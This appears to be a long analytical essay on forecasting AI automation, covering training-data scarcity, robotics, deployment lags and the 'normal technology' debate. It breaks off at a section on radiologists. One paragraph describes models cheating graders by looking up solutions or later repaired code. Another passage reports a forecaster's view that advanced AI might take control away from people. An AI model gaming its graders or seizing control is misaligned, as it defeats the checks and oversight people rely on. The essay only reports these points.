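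Text chats are an unusually complete record of the work. For other kinds of work, companies are trying to create such a record. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink report that Meta has begun to capture its employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screens to train agents. These recordings would show that a clerk opened an old file before rejecting a claim, but not what she was looking for or whether she was right to reject it.

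### What a clerk learns about one employer

Some knowledge is specific to one firm or client. After a year, a claims clerk knows which broker always sends incomplete forms, which manager wants a phone call before a large payment, and what the company promised an important customer. Public data sets contain none of this, so a developer can't teach it to a model in advance.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a June 2025 essay that models' inability to learn on the job was a main reason companies weren't getting more out of AI. People become useful over months by taking feedback and learning from their failures, whereas a model starts each session as it was when its training ended. He compared working with a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and writing better instructions for the next.

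A company can give AI its handbook and old emails at the start of every task. As models become able to read more at once, extra inference compute replaces some on-the-job training this way. This doesn't cover what nobody wrote down, such as a manager's preference for phone calls.

The alternative is to keep training the model while people use it. Cursor, which makes a code editor, described in September 2025 how it does this for a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. It uses each acceptance or rejection as a score and can release new versions several times a day. After one update, the model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28 percent larger share of them.

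Cursor gets hundreds of millions of requests a day, and each one produces immediate feedback. It also trains one model for everyone, so the model learns what programmers in general want. An insurer with 500 disputed claims a year would need 20 years to collect 10,000. Insurers could pool their cases, but many would rather not show competitors their files, and pooling would obscure what makes each firm different.

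Where deployment does produce data, improvements in AI can reinforce themselves. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink describe a 2026 model by Farboodi and colleagues in which each task generates its own training data. Better AI raises the task's output, which yields more data, which improves the AI again. Tasks whose results are easy to verify benefit most. In such a model, the order in which AI takes over tasks depends on both how hard they are and where people start using AI.

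### Can compute and money buy the data?

A developer that spends billions of dollars on chips can also pay for data, so a defender of compute thresholds can treat data as a cost that rises along with compute. Developers have started to pay. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on feedback environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimated that Anthropic was actually spending tens of millions of dollars a year on environments for coding and computer use, and expected growth of three to five times into 2026, which would still leave the total below $500 million.

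Even $1 billion is small compared with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI, a larger company, was on course to spend on research compute in 2026. The gap is much smaller for a single task. Barber and Denain say a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and one supplier estimates that developers use about $2,400 of compute to train on it.

Low spending on data could mean that data is cheap and doesn't limit progress much, or that developers can't find more good data to buy. The interviewees mostly support the second reading. One founder called keeping up quality while scaling the "number one bottleneck" and said that finding experts is easier than managing them. A researcher worried that contractors were using language models to do the work.

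How far money helps depends on what the developer is trying to buy.

**Synthetic data.** In Go, compute can replace human data completely. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, without human games, and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The rules of Go decide who won, so every extra game added reliable data. Developers do something similar when they train language models on earlier models' successful attempts in an environment. Without a reliable check, training on model output can do harm. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained indiscriminately on the output of earlier models gradually lose the rare cases, which for an insurer are the unusual claims that AI most needs to learn.

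**Paid experts.** The Swedish business article *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* (Dagens PS) reports that the American company Mercor offers doctors $110 to $250 an hour and lawyers $60 to $150 to write hard problems and correct a model's answers. The average AI trainer earns $31 an hour. Mercor's chief executive says that AI developers want three to four times as much expert work as he can supply, although he has an interest in saying so. Investors seem to believe him. They valued the company at $20 billion in November, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026).

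Experts are good at supplying exam-like problems with definite answers, which AI masters quickly. The mathematician Bogdan Grechuk, who trains models for a competitor of Mercor, said he wrote problems that he was sure no model would solve for two years, and ChatGPT answered them in half an hour. Experts can also describe how they would settle an imaginary dispute, but they can't supply the outcomes of thousands of real disputes.

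**Simulated workplaces.** SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of replica websites to train its agents at about $20,000 each, or $6 million for 300. Developers can reuse a replica for later models, but they pay for compute in every training run. Faithful copies of complex products cost more, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for the messaging program Slack. Many cheap copies are too buggy to be useful. AI can learn where to enter a payment from a copy of an insurer's software. To teach it how an angry customer reacts to a refusal, the developer also has to simulate the customer, and AI may then learn to satisfy the simulation rather than a real customer.

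**AI graders.** A second AI model can score results that no program can check, using a list of criteria called a rubric. In an example from ChinaTalk, a developer wants better slide presentations, so a supplier builds a copy of PowerPoint and hires consultants and designers to write the rubric. This suits work that is easier to judge than to do, such as slide design, where too much text is easy to spot. But a rubric leaves out what the designers know but can't put into words. They can convey some of their taste by grading sample presentations as well.

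Models can also cheat a grader, for example by looking up the solution or finding the repaired code in a later version of the project. Barber and Denain's interviewees most often named resistance to cheating as the mark of a good environment, even though newer models cheat less. Extra compute makes cheating worse if the grader stays the same, because the model gets more chances to find a flaw in the grader.

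### A joint compute and data gap

Davidson and Epoch AI both concede that they left data out. Davidson adds about 30 percent to the length of his simulated transition, partly to account for the work of gathering data. He suggests that a fuller framework might replace the effective FLOP gap with a "FLOP-data gap", which developers could cross either with more compute or with more and better data and environments. Rising investment and help from AI would speed up both. But he notes that, unlike the other inputs, high-quality data isn't already doubling every one to three years. He thinks the omission could make his forecast too fast or too slow, depending on how quickly developers can increase the supply of data.

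Epoch AI warns in its paper on *GATE* that leaving out data could make forecasts of automation too optimistic, even if compute is abundant, especially for complex tasks that need physical experiments. It proposes adding data as an input that complements compute.

The two proposals lead to very different forecasts. In the standard example, effective compute grows by four orders of magnitude in eight years, which closes the gap. Suppose useful data grows half as fast. If data can replace compute one for one, the gap closes in a little over five years. If AI needs four orders of magnitude more of each, it takes 16 years. Go is close to the first case because compute can generate the data. Settling disputed claims is closer to the second, at least until someone builds a grader that clerks trust.

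### What a forecaster would see

A compute-threshold model does not account for missing data, so a task that lacks data looks like a task with a very high threshold. Suppose contract negotiation needs 10³⁵ FLOP, and the largest training run grows from 10³² FLOP to that size in six years. Suppose the task also needs 100,000 scored negotiations, but only 1,000 exist and the supply doubles every two years. AI would then learn to negotiate contracts after a little over 13 years. At the same growth rate, the largest run would by then be about 4 × 10³⁸ FLOP, and a forecaster looking back would record this as the threshold. That is more than 400 times the 10³⁶ FLOP at which, in the model, AI can do every cognitive task.

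That figure depends more on the history of compute than on negotiation itself. If compute had grown twice as fast, AI would still have learned to negotiate in the same year, but the recorded threshold would be about 10⁴⁵ FLOP. If a developer had bought the missing 99,000 negotiations in the first year, the threshold would be 10³⁵ FLOP. A forecaster who used 4 × 10³⁸ FLOP as the threshold in a new simulation with faster compute growth would wrongly expect AI to learn to negotiate sooner.

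Forecasters can make the opposite mistake when the data arrive. ChinaTalk attributes all the gains between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 to post-training on the same pre-trained model, and part of such a gain may come from new training environments. A forecaster who counts that gain as better software will apply it to every task, including those for which nobody has collected data.

Developers could test whether a task lacks data or compute by training a small and a large model on the same negotiations. If the large model is no better, and both improve with more negotiations, the task lacks data. Forecasters mostly see only finished models, for which compute, software and data have all increased together.

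## What about tasks that need physical access?

More data might teach AI to work out why a pipe is leaking, but someone still has to replace the pipe. Davidson's forecast covers only cognitive tasks. For a plumber, these include looking at the pipe and planning the repair, but not the handiwork.

Suppose a plumber spends 100 minutes on a repair, 20 working out what is wrong and 80 cutting and fitting pipe. If AI did the diagnosis instantly, she could do a quarter more repairs a day, but each would still take her 80 minutes.

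The boundary between cognitive and physical tasks is also less clear than it looks. As she works, the plumber watches the wrench and feels whether the joint is tight. Her brain does this, so Davidson's definition, taken literally, includes it. The 10³⁶ FLOP needed for all cognitive tasks would then have to be enough for AI that can control a robot's hands, which is much harder than advising a plumber.

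Physical work also reduces the value of partial automation. Davidson estimates that AI able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. About half of the world's $100 trillion output goes to workers, and AI would do a fifth of their work. He concedes that this estimate is a bit high because many tasks include physical labour. If a quarter of workers' pay were for physical work, the figure would be $7.5 trillion.

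*GATE* puts physical and cognitive work on the same scale of complexity, so fitting a pipe has a compute threshold just as checking an insurance claim does. If fitting pipes is 70 percent of the way up that scale, then with the default settings, replacing one plumber takes about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP a year once the training run is large enough. A single Nvidia H100 chip, which cost about $30,000 in early 2025, performs about 3 × 10²² FLOP a year, so in the model it could replace 15 plumbers. The model includes ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, but it doesn't require a digital worker to have a robot body to fit pipes.

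Epoch AI acknowledges that AI has progressed more slowly in the physical world and that robots probably need a different formula. It didn't include one because nobody has good measurements of how much physical tasks are worth or what determines the output of robots.

### Why robots are harder to scale

Developers of language models started with trillions of words that people had already written, but no comparable record of movement and touch exists. Wing VC's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics* points out that YouTube has billions of hours of people cooking, cleaning and fixing things, but these videos usually lack data on depth and force. A video of a plumber tightening a nut shows how far the wrench turns but not how hard she pulls, and pulling too hard can crack the fitting.

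Developers therefore often collect data by having people steer robots through a task. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot an easy version of lacing shoes, with a 70 percent success rate. On a messier version, the rate was only 40 percent with 3,000 demonstrations.

This shortage shows up in how little compute developers use to train robotics models. Epoch AI estimated that in August 2025 the largest models for robotic manipulation (handling objects) used about 1 percent as much training compute as the largest AI models overall. Even this overstates the compute spent on robotics, because it includes the compute used to train the language and vision models they are built on. The most compute Epoch AI found for robot training alone was about 10²³ FLOP, for Nvidia's GR00T N1.5. xAI's language model Grok 4 used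 roughly 5,000 times as much.

Many of the best manipulation models come from companies that also build much larger models, so Epoch AI concludes that these companies could afford more compute for manipulation but can't yet use it effectively. It considers scarce data a key constraint and says hardware may be another. The compute gap between manipulation models and the largest models doesn't seem to be closing. On Epoch AI's trend line, compute for manipulation grew about 4.5-fold a year from 2018 to 2025, about as fast as for the largest models.

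A robot also has to act in time. An insurer can give AI ten minutes to process a claim, but a glass that slips off a table hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds. A robot can use extra inference to make up for a smaller training run when it plans a repair, but not when it catches a falling glass.

Sending every decision to a data centre adds delay, and the connection can fail, so developers run fast control on the robot itself. Helix, a system from the humanoid robot maker Figure, uses two models. One has 7 billion parameters and interprets the scene several times a second, while a much smaller one adjusts the motors 200 times a second. A more powerful chip would drain the battery faster, and the best four-legged robots already last only about two hours on a charge.

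Model size may not be what limits robots yet. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026), small models that process images and language are already good enough at parsing commands and identifying objects, so a better language model doesn't usually lead directly to a better robot. This makes it hard to place every task on a single scale of compute, because most of the compute that has gone into language models since small ones became good enough has done little to automate physical work such as plumbing.

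The cost of automating physical tasks also depends on the robot's price and how long it lasts. Unitree's G1 humanoid costs $13,500, while Figure's latest costs $130,000. Suppose a robot costs $100,000, works 7,000 hours a year and takes four times as long as a person. If it lasts three years, it costs about $19 for each hour of human work it replaces, before electricity, repairs and supervision. If it wears out after one year, it costs about $57.

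Rivière and Denain think robots' speed matters less than it seems, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. They estimate that most robots are three to ten times slower than people. A 20-hour day is therefore worth almost seven hours of human work, nearly a full shift, for the fastest of these robots, but only two hours for the slowest.

Finally, robots can hurt people. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that picks and stows goods in warehouses, works in an area that people don't enter, but a robot in a family's kitchen would have to work around people. Cutting the power stops a fixed arm fairly safely, but it can make a humanoid fall on someone.

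### What robots could do by 2026

Rivière and Denain rated robots on tasks in factories, warehouses, homes and outdoors, using whichever robot did best on each. They included only robots that act without human control. This excludes most industrial robots, which repeat scripted movements or follow a person's commands. Their ratings from February 2026 include these:

| Task | Rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
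| Picking and moving varied warehouse goods | In commercial use | Over 99 percent reliable, according to roboticists |
| Inspecting cables and seabeds underwater | In commercial use | Several companies have used robots for years |
| Delivering food | Pilot projects | Small zones in a handful of cities |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Works in the lab | About 95 percent accurate over an hour, four times slower than a person |
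| Folding laundry | Works in the lab | 95 percent success on T-shirts and shorts, 75 percent on harder items such as jeans |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Serious limits in the lab | Robots can do some steps, but none has done the whole task |
| Connecting cables inside a computer | Serious limits in the lab | Robots can plug cables into easily reached ports |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | A robot positions planks while a person drives the screws |

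Companies supplied many of these figures themselves, and short videos of successful attempts are weak evidence of reliability. The best evidence comes from robots that worked for months. Dyna Robotics' robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99 percent passed quality checks. But household laundry varies much more than those towels did.

Robots do best where their surroundings are controlled or small errors are harmless. A robot can cross a room ten centimetres off course, but it can't pick up a glass with an error that large. This is why self-driving taxis, mining trucks and underwater vehicles are in commercial use while robot cooks aren't. Warehouse work is also easier to automate than plumbing, because a warehouse can rearrange its shelves to suit a robot, while a plumber works in a different house every day.

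Rivière and Denain therefore consider transfer, the ability to cope with new places and objects, the main bottleneck. There are early signs of it. Physical Intelligence trained a robot model on data from about 104 homes and says the model can tidy homes it hasn't seen, although it often fails on the first try. Another of its models folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. But the company's robots averaged only about a 52 percent success rate on harder challenges, such as using a key.

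### Being there

Some jobs, such as teaching, Erdil's example, require a person on site but little dexterity. An AI tutor might explain fractions better than a teacher, but a school still needs an adult in the room with 30 seven-year-olds.

The difficult part of an inspection is often getting to the site. An insurer may need to see the inside of a burnt house before it pays a claim, and AI can't judge the damage without pictures. A homeowner with a phone can supply some of them, and so can a drone. Flyability's $29,000 Elios 3 drone can inspect boilers and mine shafts on its own, and underwater robots do work that would otherwise require divers. The insurer no longer needs an expert on site, but it still needs a person or a machine there, and inspecting behind a wall also requires someone to open it.

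Experiments take time as well as access. Builders commonly test the strength of concrete by crushing a sample 28 days after it is poured. AI could design a better mix in seconds, but a faster computer wouldn't make the concrete harden any sooner. More chips help only if a laboratory can test more mixes at once or a simulation can replace the test. Davidson mentions physical experiments as a possible bottleneck for hardware research, which speeds up later training runs in his simulation. If AI can design chips much faster than people can make and test them, the next training run will come later than he forecasts.

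The law may also require someone with particular qualifications to do a task. In many places, a licensed engineer has to sign the plans for a bridge and a doctor has to certify a death. AI could prepare the documents, but the signature makes a person answerable for them. Epoch AI lists regulated occupations such as judges and lawyers among the bottlenecks missing from *GATE*. More compute could make AI more reliable and so persuade lawmakers to change the rules, but no one can predict from a compute threshold when they will.

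### The case that physical work will catch up

Some researchers and companies expect robots to follow the same path as language models. In *Neural Scaling Laws for Embodied AI*, Sartor and Thompson (2024) reviewed 198 papers and found that robots performed better as their models, data and compute grew. Activant Capital, an investor, reports that Generalist AI trained its GEN-0 model on more than 270,000 hours of real manipulation data, about ten times more than any earlier robot data set. Generalist AI says results improved predictably with more data, as they had for language models.

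That is as many hours as one person spends awake in 46 years. Someone who read for 270,000 hours at 250 words a minute would read four billion words, whereas language models train on trillions. An hour of movement isn't equivalent to an hour of reading, but the comparison suggests that robot developers could collect much more data.

Developers are also trying to reduce the amount of robot data they need. According to Wing VC, Rhoda AI trains a model on hundreds of millions of internet videos, then adapts it to a particular robot with as little as 10 to 20 hours of that robot's own data. Other companies train robots in simulation, where more compute produces more practice, as it did for Go. Simulation works better for moving around than for handling objects, because a robot can't learn to tighten a nut in a simulator that gets friction and contact forces wrong.

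Large fleets of robots could supply the rest of the data. The roughly 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 could record more than 270,000 hours in a day if each worked for 20 hours. But most of them can't do much useful work, so buyers mainly want them for research or marketing. The robots have to become useful before enough people will buy them to produce the data that would make them more useful. Warehouses may offer a way around this problem, because simpler robots already pay for themselves there.

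Progress could be fast if the data become available. Developers could train robot models 100 times larger without waiting for new chips, and Epoch AI calls this unused compute an "overhang". At the growth rate in the standard example, a hundredfold increase takes four years, so a forecaster who expected robots to stay four years behind language models would then be too pessimistic.

Good robot software would still need robots to run on. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) describes a scenario in which capable humanoids cause a surge in demand at the end of 2027. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Production would also need more precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, since the current supply is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and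 Rivière think factories could be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million if suppliers expand aggressively.

If robot production reached 10 million in 2030 and doubled every year after that, the number in use would pass one billion in 2036, assuming none wore out. Billions of people do physical work, so even at that pace robots would take years to replace them. Copying software is much quicker. The ten trillion copies of AI in Davidson's arithmetic would be a million for every robot built in 2030.

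More production should also make robots cheaper. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd puts the cost of a humanoid at about $100,000, with perhaps 10,000 made a year, and assumes that costs fall by 20 percent with each doubling of production. At 10 million a year, a robot would cost about $11,000. Todd notes that estimates of this rate for other industries range from 5 to 40 percent. At 5 percent, the robot would still cost about $60,000.

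Denain and Rivière leave out what might happen once robots help build other robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that the amount of physical labour could then eventually double within days. It predicts that physical production will speed up later than AI research and more slowly at first, starting with people who work under AI's direction. In plumbing, AI could guide an untrained helper through the 80 minutes of cutting and fitting. The customer might pay much less for the repair, and the plumber might lose her job, even though no robot does any of the work.

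## How long does deployment take once AI can do a task?

Threshold models mostly leave out the deployment lag, which is the time between AI being able to do a task and doing it in ordinary use. For example, an AI system that beats an insurer's clerks on every test saves the insurer no money until the insurer uses it.

In the Full Takeoff Model, AI takes over a task, such as processing insurance claims, across the whole economy as soon as the largest training run passes the threshold and there is enough compute to run the copies. The simulation includes a delay for new chip designs, because manufacturers may have to upgrade or build factories first, but no delay for deploying AI. In the median run, world output is doubling about every eight months by one year before full automation. Davidson thinks this growth is too fast, partly because the model has no deployment lag.

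*GATE* adds adjustment costs, which make it more expensive to build up chips and other equipment quickly. If the cost rose with the square of the speed, for example, adding a given number of chips in one year would cost twice as much as adding them over two. Adjustment costs slow the growth of compute, so AI crosses each threshold later. But they don't represent the months an insurer spends rewriting its procedures after AI crosses a threshold.

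Davidson expects the lag to be short in AI research and chip production, the two activities that speed up later training runs in his simulation. Neither deals with the public, so both face fewer regulations and have no customers who distrust AI. If he is right, leaving out the lag distorts his forecast of output much more than his forecast of what AI can do. Software development at AI companies seems to fit his expectation. According to the 2026 essay *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has written about 90 percent of its own code. Chip production fits less clearly, because a better chip design still needs a factory to make it.

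### From a model to ordinary use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in an April 2025 essay that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They divide the process into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from the legal review journal Jotwell, building a better language model is invention, using it to make a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

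In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption by individuals and the slower adaptation of organisations and laws. Each stage from invention to adaptation needs its own measure: benchmarks for invention, experiments on users' productivity for innovation, surveys for early adoption, and economic statistics for adaptation. A threshold model goes straight from the first stage to the last. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that step. A May 2025 post in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, is subtitled "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts".

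The main historical example of slow deployment is the electrification of factories. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove machines in American factories in 1900, and about half by 1920. Factory productivity grew quickly only in the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David made this example famous in 1990.

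In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts connected each machine to it. Many owners at first replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shaft and belts, which saved little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the others. This often required new buildings and managers who had learned to run them. An insurer that gives its clerks a chatbot and changes nothing else is in a similar position to the owners who kept the shaft and belts.

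Forty years overstates the delay after switching became worthwhile, though, because electricity became much cheaper over that time and motors improved. For many owners, switching wasn't worthwhile in the 1880s. Davidson's threshold also requires that an organisation could profitably make the changes needed within a year. A factory that needed a new building would fail that test, which would put the threshold for electric power decades after 1882. Defining the threshold this way removes much of the lag, but it also makes the threshold depend on the age of the buildings as well as on the technology.

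### Where the time goes

Some of the delay comes from engineering work. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's September 2025 guide in AI as Normal Technology, OpenAI sends its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, where they work with farmers on recommendations for using pesticides. Small obstacles in a product can also delay use. The guide reports that hardly anyone used ChatGPT's "thinking" models nearly a year after OpenAI first released them, but use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically.

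Changing how people work usually takes longer. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) draws on the sociologist Everett Rogers's theory that an organisation learns about a technology, is persuaded of its value, decides to adopt it, implements it and then confirms the decision. Most failures happen in the last two steps. *The Deployment Wall* argues that because almost any company can now buy the best models, differences in results must come from companies' ability to absorb new knowledge. That goes too far, since companies also do different work, but the argument is a good reason to expect AI to take over a task at different times in different companies, even when they all use the same model.

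Rules and liability can delay a whole industry. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology even though this is widely known to be costly. No airline can modernise it alone. An insurer faces a milder version of this if a regulator has to approve automated decisions, or if it is unclear who must pay when AI wrongly refuses a claim.

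An apparent deployment lag may also be a lack of capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI can make more accurate diagnoses than doctors in some simulated settings, but isn't reliable or consistent enough for real clinics. A hospital that waits for a more reliable system is still waiting for AI that can do the job. The length of the lag therefore depends on when the forecaster starts counting. For driving, it is 25 years counting from the 1995 trip across the United States, but only a few years counting from the first cars that were safe with nobody at the wheel.

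Narayanan uses self-driving cars to argue that slow adoption also slows invention. He says AI developers have already used up much of what they can learn from the internet, so AI now has to learn by doing, which requires people to use it. In the Full Takeoff Model and *GATE*, automation speeds up AI development only by increasing the investment and research that go into compute and software. Neither model includes what AI learns from being used.

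### AI that works but doesn't pay

AI may be able to do a task and still cost more than the people who do it. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They identified 420 tasks in O\*NET that a vision system might do, such as checking products for defects. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a system would have to be to replace workers, estimated the cost of building and running such a system for five years, and compared that cost with workers' pay.

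Of the wages American businesses pay for visual tasks that AI could do, only 23 percent go to tasks that would be worthwhile to automate. In one example, a bakery has five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6 percent of their time checking whether ingredients have spoiled. A camera and a trained model could do this, but would save only about $14,000 a year in wages.

Most of a system's cost doesn't depend on how much work it does, so it has to do enough work to pay for itself. Svanberg and colleagues call this amount of work the minimum viable scale. At their 5 percent discount rate, the bakery's savings over five years are worth about $65,000 today. A system that cost $1 million over that time would need at least 16 such bakeries to pay for itself, assuming that adding bakeries cost nothing. A brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2024) reports that most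 of the systems would pay for themselves only as a cloud service for a whole sector or the whole economy.

Greater accuracy also makes a system more expensive. In Svanberg and colleagues' formula, halving the error rate takes roughly 320 times as many training examples. Costs rise with the complexity of the judgment as well. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), which studies a similar set of tasks, contrasts a system that makes 20 yes-or-no checks with one that distinguishes 500 animal species.

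The 23 percent estimate is probably too low now, because it assumes that each system needs its own training data. General models can interpret photographs without special training, which removes much of the cost of preparing a system for one task. The bakery would still have to install a camera and get someone to act on the warnings, to save $14,000 a year. For a task like this, when automation becomes profitable depends on how many bakeries share a system as well as on the compute used to train it.

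### When it pays to wait

Rapid progress can delay deployment. Suppose connecting AI to an insurer's records costs $3 million today and would save $1 million a year, and the insurer plans five years ahead. If it builds the system now, it gains $2 million overall. If the cost halves every year, waiting one year gives it four years of savings for $1.5 million, a gain of $2.5 million. Waiting two years reduces the gain to $2.25 million. The insurer does best by waiting one year, even though building now would be profitable.

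*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) extends this reasoning into a model of when companies should adopt AI. A company should commit early if the immediate savings are large, if it learns a lot from using the system, and if the system can use later models. Otherwise it may be better to wait, or to run small trials that teach staff skills they can still use with the next model. Adoption figures are therefore hard to interpret. A company with many disconnected trials may be indecisive or may be learning what it needs, while another may have a large system only because it committed too soon.

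### How many companies use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they use AI. At first it asked only about using AI to produce goods or services, and the share that did rose from under 4 percent in September 2023 to roughly 10 percent two years later. In late 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the share answering yes rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). Joining the two series would show a sudden near-doubling that came mostly from the new wording.

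Economists often describe the spread of a technology with a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches a ceiling. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) uses one for the share of automatable tasks that companies actually automate. It attributes the gap between what companies could automate and what they do automate to the costs of checking AI's work, legal liability and integration. If the Census figures follow such a curve up to 100 percent, half of American businesses will use AI after a little over three more years, and 90 percent after about nine. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on only two data points. The Census counts a business even if it uses AI for just one small job, so replacing workers on whole tasks would presumably take longer.

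Large companies are ahead in deploying AI, but their profits show little effect so far. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. Some of the benefits may come later, and others may not exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which experienced programmers believed AI was making them faster, although it slowed them by 19 percent on complex tasks.

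Other figures show much faster uptake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. By August 2024, less than two years after the first mass-market generative AI product, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI. Personal computers took three years to reach 20 percent.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most of these people used AI only occasionally. AI use took up 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours, and they estimate that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent. They add that anyone can try a chatbot for free, while personal computers were expensive. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a survey of adults misses companies that build AI into their own software, and probably the heaviest users.

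Revenue reflects some of that use. OpenAI's annualised revenue was over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News, and over $40 billion by August 2026, according to The Business Times. Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to one source cited by Reuters. Davidson estimates that AI would have to add about $500 billion a year to world output to have automated 1 percent of cognitive tasks. The two companies' combined revenue is about a fifth of that. Revenue is only a rough guide because customers may gain more than they pay, but it suggests that AI use is growing very quickly from a low level.

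### What happens if the delays shrink

AI's abilities are well ahead of its use. By the third quarter of 2025, the best models gave usable answers on more than 70 percent of the 90-minute tasks that Mertens and colleagues tested. At about that time, fewer than one in five American businesses used AI. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that companies could do much more with existing models.

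If the delay were the same for every task, the effects of automation would come later but at the same pace. In the earlier example of an economy with 100 tasks, AI becomes able to do the last 80 over eight years, at ten a year. With a ten-year lag, AI takes over those tasks between year 10 and year 18, still at ten a year.

If each year's AI is easier to install than the last, the lag might shorten by nine months a year. It would still be ten years for the first of the 80 tasks, but only four for the last. AI would take over the first task in year 10 and the last in year 12, so tasks that AI became able to do over eight years would be automated in two, at 40 a year. If the lag shrank by more than a year each year, newer AI would be in use before older AI. Because it could do the old tasks too, AI would take over nearly all of them at once.

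Davidson gives two reasons to expect shorter lags. Using weak AI takes more reorganisation than using strong AI, and AI well above human ability could speed up its own deployment, or remove the delays by taking control away from people. He therefore thinks that AI's effects could arrive more suddenly than its abilities did. He considers it plausible that AI capable of killing everyone will exist before AI adds $10 trillion a year to world output.

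Adoption could also bunch together if companies wait for better AI. If insurers have similar costs, waiting stops being profitable for all of them in the same year. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* finds that fast adoption makes a damaging spiral of job losses more likely because institutions have less time to adapt.

But lags could also grow. The first tasks may be ones like drafting emails, which people can hand over without anyone's permission, and the last may be ones like judging court cases, which would need new laws. If the lag rose from two years for the first task to ten for the last, AI would take over the 80 tasks between year 2 and year 18, or five a year. No one has measured deployment lags for enough tasks to know which pattern is more likely.

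### The dispute over normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities improve rapidly, so they don't think a disappointing or impressive model should change anyone's view of their thesis. That makes the thesis hard to test with benchmarks, but it can be tested with deployment figures, and they have predicted that the world in 2027 will look much like the world in 2025. Others expect an even slower process. The newsletter Interconnects describes the present as the first five years of a 50-year diffusion.

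*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to the comparison with electricity and instead compares AI to search engines, social media and smartphones, which spread within years. These are good precedents for personal use of chatbots, since people could adopt those technologies without asking an employer. They are weaker precedents for claims checking, which an insurer has to reorganise to use AI.

The same essay concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about the pace, and that they are closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But it argues that adoption is slow because of how institutions work, which doesn't make AI an ordinary technology. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* also objects to the name, because Narayanan himself has described a future in which chief executives leave most big decisions to AI. He and Kapoor have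 since said that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

The most important disagreement for forecasts is whether AI can remove the obstacles to its own use. Narayanan and Kapoor think it can't, because the obstacles lie outside the AI system, so improving its design doesn't affect them. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, those who expect rapid diffusion reply that AI, unlike past technologies, can help to install itself.

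Both can be right about different parts of the delay. Suppose an insurer needs ten months to connect AI to its records, four to retrain its staff and twelve to get a regulator's approval, one after another. If AI wrote the connecting software in a month, the total would fall from 26 months to 17. Much better AI could shorten the retraining too, but the insurer would still wait a year for the regulator. A new insurer with no old records and no clerks to retrain could skip the first two steps and take customers while the established company was still adapting, but it would also need the regulator's approval.

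## Why are there still radiologists?

Radiology looked like an easy specialty to automate because radiologists work from images that are already digital. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose later guess about AGI Korinek and Suh used in their scenarios, told a machine learning conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Hinton thought it completely obvious that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most. Ten years later, in 2026, American employers were advertising more than 7,000 jobs for radiologists.

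### Did AI match radiologists?

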